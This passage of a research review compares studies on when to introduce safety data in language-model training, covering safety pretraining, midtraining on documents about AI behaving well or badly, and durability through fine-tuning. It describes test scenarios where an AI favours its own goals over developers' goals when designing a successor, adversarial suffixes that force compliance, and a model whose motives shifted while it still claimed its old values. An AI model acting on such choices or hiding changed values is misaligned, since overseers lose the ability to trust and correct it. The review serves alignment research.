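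Sam and colleagues pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each. Their safety data came from *Safety Pretraining* (Maini et al., 2025), which used a language model to rewrite harmful web pages. Some rewritten pages kept the facts but explained why acting on them would be dangerous. The most harmful pages became conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. One version of the experiment also marked harmful text by inserting a special tag at about 5% of token positions, chosen at random.

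Maini and colleagues used such safety data from the first step. Sam and colleagues introduced it after 0, 20 or 60% of pretraining, or not at all. Before that point, their models trained only on safe text, whereas models with a delayed filter first train on raw harmful text.

The best starting point depended on decoding, the procedure that turns a model's probabilities into text. Sam and colleagues compared two methods:

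- **Top-k decoding** is a standard method. At each position, the program keeps the k most probable tokens, here ten, and picks one of them at random according to their probabilities.
- **SafeBeam** uses the tag. The program develops ten possible continuations side by side, checks how probable the tag is as the next token of each, and drops the half where it is most probable. In harmful training text, the tag appears at about 5% of positions. A well-trained model should therefore give it a probability of around 0.05 when its own text turns harmful, and close to zero otherwise.

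The table shows which starting point gave the safest model.

| Test | Top-k | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further fine-tuning on mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
| With an adversarial suffix | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

An adversarial suffix is a string of tokens that an algorithm optimises to make a particular model comply with a harmful request. The result after fine-tuning on mathematics is less certain than it appears in the table, because the paper's abstract gives the best start for top-k as 20 to 60%, while the graph's caption gives 0 or 20%.

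Feng and colleagues cite this study as showing that safety interventions work better the earlier they start. The February 2026 text supports this claim for most of the SafeBeam tests, but not for ordinary decoding.

Starting earlier also means training on more safety data. Compared with a model that starts at 0%, one that starts at 20% gets about 80% as much, and one that starts at 60% gets about 40%. The extra data probably helps SafeBeam, which depends on how well the model has learned to predict the tag. For ordinary decoding, Sam and colleagues argue that timing must matter apart from the amount of data, because the models with the most safety data were not the safest. But there could be a best amount of safety data, beyond which more does harm. A fairer comparison would make the safety data denser in the runs that start later, so that every model gets the same amount. It would also repeat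 the pretraining runs, since the error bars for top-k reflect only repeated sampling of answers.

Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may learn only shallow rules about safety if it sees safety data before it has learned much about language and the world, but they did not test this. Starting early did not damage the models' general abilities. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 37.2% for the model that received safety data from the start (0%) and 36.1% for the one that never received it.

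With top-k decoding, the model trained without safety data was the least safe base model, even though its training text was all safe. This fits the finding in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li et al., 2025) that toxic text in pretraining can help a model represent toxicity and so make toxic behaviour easier to train away. A model trained on very little harmful content may not recognise it in a request.

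### Documents about well-behaved AI

Tice and colleagues tested whether training a model on text about AI systems behaving badly makes it more likely to behave badly itself. They wrote 4,174 test questions in which an AI has to choose between two actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the new system loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. In every question, the misaligned action would help an AI pursue a wide range of its own goals.

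They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. Other language models wrote documents, such as news articles, lecture transcripts and science fiction, in which AI systems face situations like those in the questions and choose well or badly. Some models trained on 5.5 billion tokens of these documents, spread throughout pretraining and midtraining. Others trained on 0.5 billion tokens of them, either during midtraining or in an extra billion tokens of training at the end.

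All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training, both of which included some safety examples. Each cell in the table gives the rate of misaligned choices first for the base model, then after post-training.

| Timing of the documents | Good behaviour | Good behaviour, with other text about AI filtered out | Bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% → 34.9% | 30.9% → 30.8% | 44.7% → 34.9% |
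| Throughout | 9.2% → 13.2% | 4.2% → 15.6% | 50.8% → 26.9% |
| Midtraining only | 6.0% → 24.2% | 2.3% → 20.4% | 67.2% → 44.6% |
| Very end only | 0.9% → 15.2% | 2.8% → 11.9% | 73.5% → 45.7% |

When the documents about good behaviour appeared throughout training, they lowered the rate at which the base model chose misaligned actions from 45% to 9%. They also lowered it from 40% to 6% on 1,503 questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents, so the model had not just memorised what to do in particular situations. But choosing at random would give a rate of 50%, so the documents may have given the model a consistent preference where it previously had only a weak one. That is probably easier than overturning a strong preference for misaligned actions.

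On ordinary text, the base model changed most when the documents came last. After post-training, the model trained on them throughout did slightly better than the one trained on them at the end (13.2% against 15.2%, where lower is better). When a system prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, their results were nearly the same, at 9.3% and 9.4%.

With filtered text, the model that had the documents at the very end did better instead. The filter removed the roughly 9% of pretraining documents that mentioned AI or described other intelligent non-human beings negatively. Tice and colleagues trained only one model for each condition, and their error bars cover different wordings of the prompt. The two comparisons point in opposite directions, so they give no good reason to prefer either timing. But they show that a small amount of text at the very end can have a similar effect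 to about ten times as much text spread throughout training.

The learning rate may have made the late documents more effective. Tice and colleagues raised it to three quarters of its original peak at the start of midtraining, and again for the extra training at the end. The same documents might have less effect at the end of a single decaying schedule.

Timing seemed to matter more for documents about bad behaviour. Adding them at the end of training raised the rate of misaligned choices after post-training from 35% to 46%, while including them throughout training lowered it to 27%. Tice and colleagues suggest the same explanation as Kenneth Li and colleagues, that early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier for post-training to target. That can't be the whole explanation, because the rate in the model trained on these documents throughout had already fallen sharply before post-training,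 within the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, when the proportion of bad documents was still the same. That model also trained on about ten times as many of these documents as the models that got them late, so the amount may matter as much as the timing.

Tice and colleagues tested durability by fine-tuning the finished models on another 730 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. The models generally kept the rates they had after post-training, and the researchers found no sign of the return towards pretrained behaviour that elasticity predicts. In their discussion, they don't compare models trained on the documents early with models trained on them late, so this experiment doesn't settle which timing has the more durable effect.

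### What survives later fine-tuning

Feng and colleagues made durability the subject of their experiments, though they mostly used music, chemistry and general instructions instead of safety data. A typical experiment had three stages:

1. Pretrain a model on web text, with or without some music data mixed in.
2. Post-train it on music until its loss on new music stops improving.
3. Fine-tune it on chemistry, then measure its loss on music again.

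λ is the share of the music data that was also included in pretraining. In models with 135 million parameters, raising λ from 0 to 1 hardly changed the loss on music after the second stage, but steadily reduced it after the third. Two models can therefore look equally good at music when they are released but differ in how much of that ability they keep after further training.

In this experiment, a higher λ also gave the model more music data in total. Feng and colleagues therefore ran another in which each model read every piece of music data once, either in pretraining or in post-training. If the total is D tokens,

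music tokens in pretraining = λ × D

music tokens in post-training = (1 − λ) × D

With 300 million tokens and a λ of 0.25, for example, 75 million go into pretraining and 225 million into post-training. Moving more of the data into pretraining made the model worse at music immediately after post-training but better at it after the chemistry stage. Feng and colleagues conclude that the best split lies between the extremes. But they report that retention kept improving as λ increased, so an intermediate split seems best mainly for a developer who cares about both immediate performance and retention.

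Feng and colleagues explain the result with the zero-gradient argument about features that pretraining never formed. If pretraining includes some music, the model can develop features that only music needs, and training on chemistry should then change them little. This explanation comes from a linear network, and they did not look for such features in the language models.

The benefit mostly held in models with 1 billion parameters. However, early exposure did not noticeably improve the trade-off between retaining the instruction data and learning music when the post-training data was FLAN, a collection of instructions. It did improve the trade-off with Tulu 3, a more modern mixture of instructions that includes safety examples. The Tulu 3 test is the closest of these experiments to safety training, but it measured loss on the whole mixture and did not test safety separately.

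Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, also helped models retain a skill, as early exposure did, when the researchers used it in post-training. At 1 billion parameters, it helped even models that had no early exposure. A developer who can't repeat pretraining may therefore still get some of the benefit.

Feng and colleagues also looked for the effect in a public model, OLMo-2-7B. They fine-tuned its instruction-tuned version on chemistry and measured how much its loss rose on 50,000 examples from its earlier post-training. The loss rose less on examples that the base model had already predicted well. Among examples that the instruction-tuned model predicted equally well, those the base model had also predicted well were forgotten about a quarter as much as those it had predicted poorly. This is only a correlation, because they could not vary what the model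 had read in pretraining, and the two groups of examples may differ in other ways.

Feng and colleagues included the post-training data in pretraining at most once. A developer with very little safety data might have to repeat it many times to spread it over a long training run, and the model could then begin to memorise it. Feng and colleagues also cite earlier work in which mixing specialised data into pretraining improved performance immediately, so the benefit is not always delayed.

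### How much of the disagreement remains

The results of Tice and colleagues and Feng and colleagues are easier to reconcile if we separate immediate behaviour from durability. With ordinary text, the base model behaved best when the documents came at the very end, but its rate of misaligned choices then rose by 14 points during post-training. The rate rose by only 4 points in the model that had the documents throughout, as we would expect if early data made the behaviour more durable. With filtered text, however, the rates rose by 9 and 11 points respectively, so the closest thing to a repeat of the experiment did not show the same pattern.

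The studies also mean different things by "early". Feng and colleagues count data as early if it arrives at any time during pretraining rather than in post-training. By that standard, even the documents that Tice and colleagues added at the very end of pretraining were early. Both studies could therefore be right. Introducing safety data before post-training may help, but exactly when it arrives during pretraining may not matter much.

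The disagreement with Sam and colleagues is harder to explain. Under ordinary decoding, their models that started safety data at 20 or 60% of pretraining were already safer as base models than those that started at 0%, before any later training could wear the behaviour away. The choice of decoding method explains why they also found an advantage for starting at 0%. But the advantage of waiting might come from the timing, the smaller amount of safety data, or chance differences between single runs.

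None of the three studies supports the claim that safety data must be introduced before early structures settle. Every run that introduced safety data early kept adding it until the end of pretraining, so we can't tell whether the early part helped. If the early part alone were enough, a developer could stop adding safety data after the first tenth of pretraining and still get a safer model. The pronoun rule that small models learned and then lost suggests that it isn't enough, since the rule disappeared even though the training data still contained some evidence for it.

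Researchers could test this with a window design, as for filtering. They would give one model half a billion tokens of safety data in the first tenth of pretraining and another model the same data in the last tenth. Both models would then get the same post-training and harmless fine-tuning.

### Adding safety data just before post-training

Several other studies from 2026 add safety data near the end of base-model training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), one version of Pythia-1B finished pretraining on safety text and another on ordinary web text. Both then went through the same kind of supervised fine-tuning, followed by preference training, which reduced safety by 10.5 points in the first model and 25.3 points in the second. The comparison is less exact because the models already differed in safety before preference training, but experiments with OLMo gave a similar result.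 Safety data added late can therefore make safety more durable, as long as it comes before post-training.

In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained base models on about 200 million tokens of dangerous and ordinary requests. For each request, the model learned to consider what the user wants, which facts are relevant and what might follow from an answer. They then fine-tuned the models on about 10,000 examples. Either half of these examples were about safety or none were. They also tried midtraining on data from *Safety Pretraining* and from Tice and colleagues. The table shows how often models with 8 billion parameters complied with harmful requests.

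| Midtraining data | Fine-tuning half about safety | Fine-tuning without safety examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 11.6% |
| *Safety Pretraining* | 5.0% | 15.9% |
| Tice and colleagues | 4.6% | 18.0% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 3.4% | 5.1% |

All three kinds of midtraining helped when the later fine-tuning included safety examples. Without those examples, two of the three left the model less safe than one that had no safety midtraining. The differences are partly due to different models having written the fine-tuning examples. Zhao and colleagues' data may have had an unfair advantage, because their fine-tuning examples followed the same pattern of reasoning as their midtraining. The midtrained model had also written its own examples, so even ordinary tasks may have given it practice in thinking about consequences.

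In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the same reasoning examples in two ways. The model complied with 22.8% of harmful requests after supervised fine-tuning on the examples, and 7.5% after midtraining on them. They conclude that the stage of training matters, but both versions started from the same finished base model, so neither received the data earlier than the other. The difference probably comes from how each stage uses the data. For instance, in midtraining the model also learned to predict the users' requests, while fine-tuning often trains it only on the answers.

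### Conflicting examples and reinforcement learning

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) ran the most demanding tests of late insertion. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships. The AI can follow a charter of rules for choosing crews fairly, or hire the cheapest crew. They midtrained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens, half of them from documents about AI dispatchers that follow the charter. Then they fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the crew the charter selects is also the cheapest.

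When following the charter later conflicted with choosing the cheapest crew, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The fine-tuning examples fitted either motive, so the midtraining had determined which one the model learned. But when Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that clearly favoured the cheapest crew, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. It could still describe the charter and still claimed to prefer following rules to making a profit, so a developer who only asked the model about its values would not have noticed the change.

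The midtraining also generalised weakly. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. The model followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model whose midtraining had not mentioned the charter. In a 27-billion-parameter model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The effect shrank further when the midtraining documents only described those two clauses instead of showing them in action.

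Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. In a 26-billion-parameter model, midtraining raised the rate of charter-following choices by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model reasoned before answering, it sometimes quoted the charter but still chose the cheaper crew.

These results show how easily later training can override a motive from midtraining, at least in an invented world where the model had little other reason to care about the charter. They don't show that adding the documents earlier would have worked better, because Baines and colleagues added them only during midtraining. Most of their experiments also had only one run per condition.

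Other tests with reinforcement learning give mixed results. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* trained models on about 340 million tokens of the documents from Tice and colleagues, then on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. According to Baines and colleagues, the documents' effects tended to disappear during the reasoning training, and the documents did not clearly improve behaviour in realistic conversations or agent tasks. They also report that Anthropic researchers got a more lasting result with documents about the principles Claude should follow, which improved its behaviour on new agent tasks even after reinforcement learning.

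Zhao and colleagues also found that safety could last through reinforcement learning. They compared 4-billion-parameter models trained only on general tasks with models that also had safety tasks and rewards. Without the safety tasks and rewards, an ordinary base model scored 13.2 points lower on safety, but a midtrained one scored only 1.4 points lower. These general tasks did not directly train the model against what it had learned, unlike the conflicting examples that Baines and colleagues used.

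### Safety training that starts after pretraining

*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) tested whether safety training must begin in pretraining to last. It used models that regularly pause to assess whether their own text is safe. Some learned to do this only in post-training, and others in both stages. Both kinds of model remained robust after fine-tuning on harmless data. When the fine-tuning was designed to make them harmful, the models that had learned the habit only in post-training soon lost it, while the others retained it better. The others had also had more practice, so their advantage may not come from timing alone.

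*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports another case in which late safety training lasted. The researchers trained AI agents for safety, then for helpfulness, and measured how much of the gain in safety remained:

persistence = (S₁₂ − S₂) / (S₁ − S₂)

Here S₁ is the safety score after safety training alone, S₂ is the score after helpfulness training alone, and S₁₂ is the score after both in that order. If the three scores were 90, 40 and 80, persistence would be (80 − 40) / (90 − 40), or 0.8. The researchers found that safety persisted through helpfulness training, even though safety training had begun only in post-training. Whether late safety training lasts therefore depends partly on the training that follows it. Helpfulness training may leave safe behavior intact, whereas training on harmful examples directly trains the model against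 it.

### What developers do

Developers introduce safety data at different stages. Microsoft AI (2026) says that pretraining and midtraining gave its MAI-Thinking-1 model broad knowledge but did not specify how it should behave. The company taught the model to follow safety signals during reinforcement learning, where one of three specialist models focused on helpfulness and safety.

Geodesic Research, the group behind the study by Tice and colleagues, reports that leading developers, including Anthropic, now use pretraining or midtraining to shape how their models behave. It also acknowledges that this approach does not suit every case once a model goes through commercial developers' post-training. The group now studies how to prepare models for long periods of reinforcement learning, which it thinks could cause misalignment that may be hard to remove later.

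Developers can try late insertion on a model they already have. Tice and colleagues' complete training run took about 20,000 processor-hours and cost roughly $35,000, for a model that was small by commercial standards. The extra training at the end used 1 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of the total. A developer could therefore test many versions of the safety documents on one base model before deciding whether to include any of them from the start of the next run.
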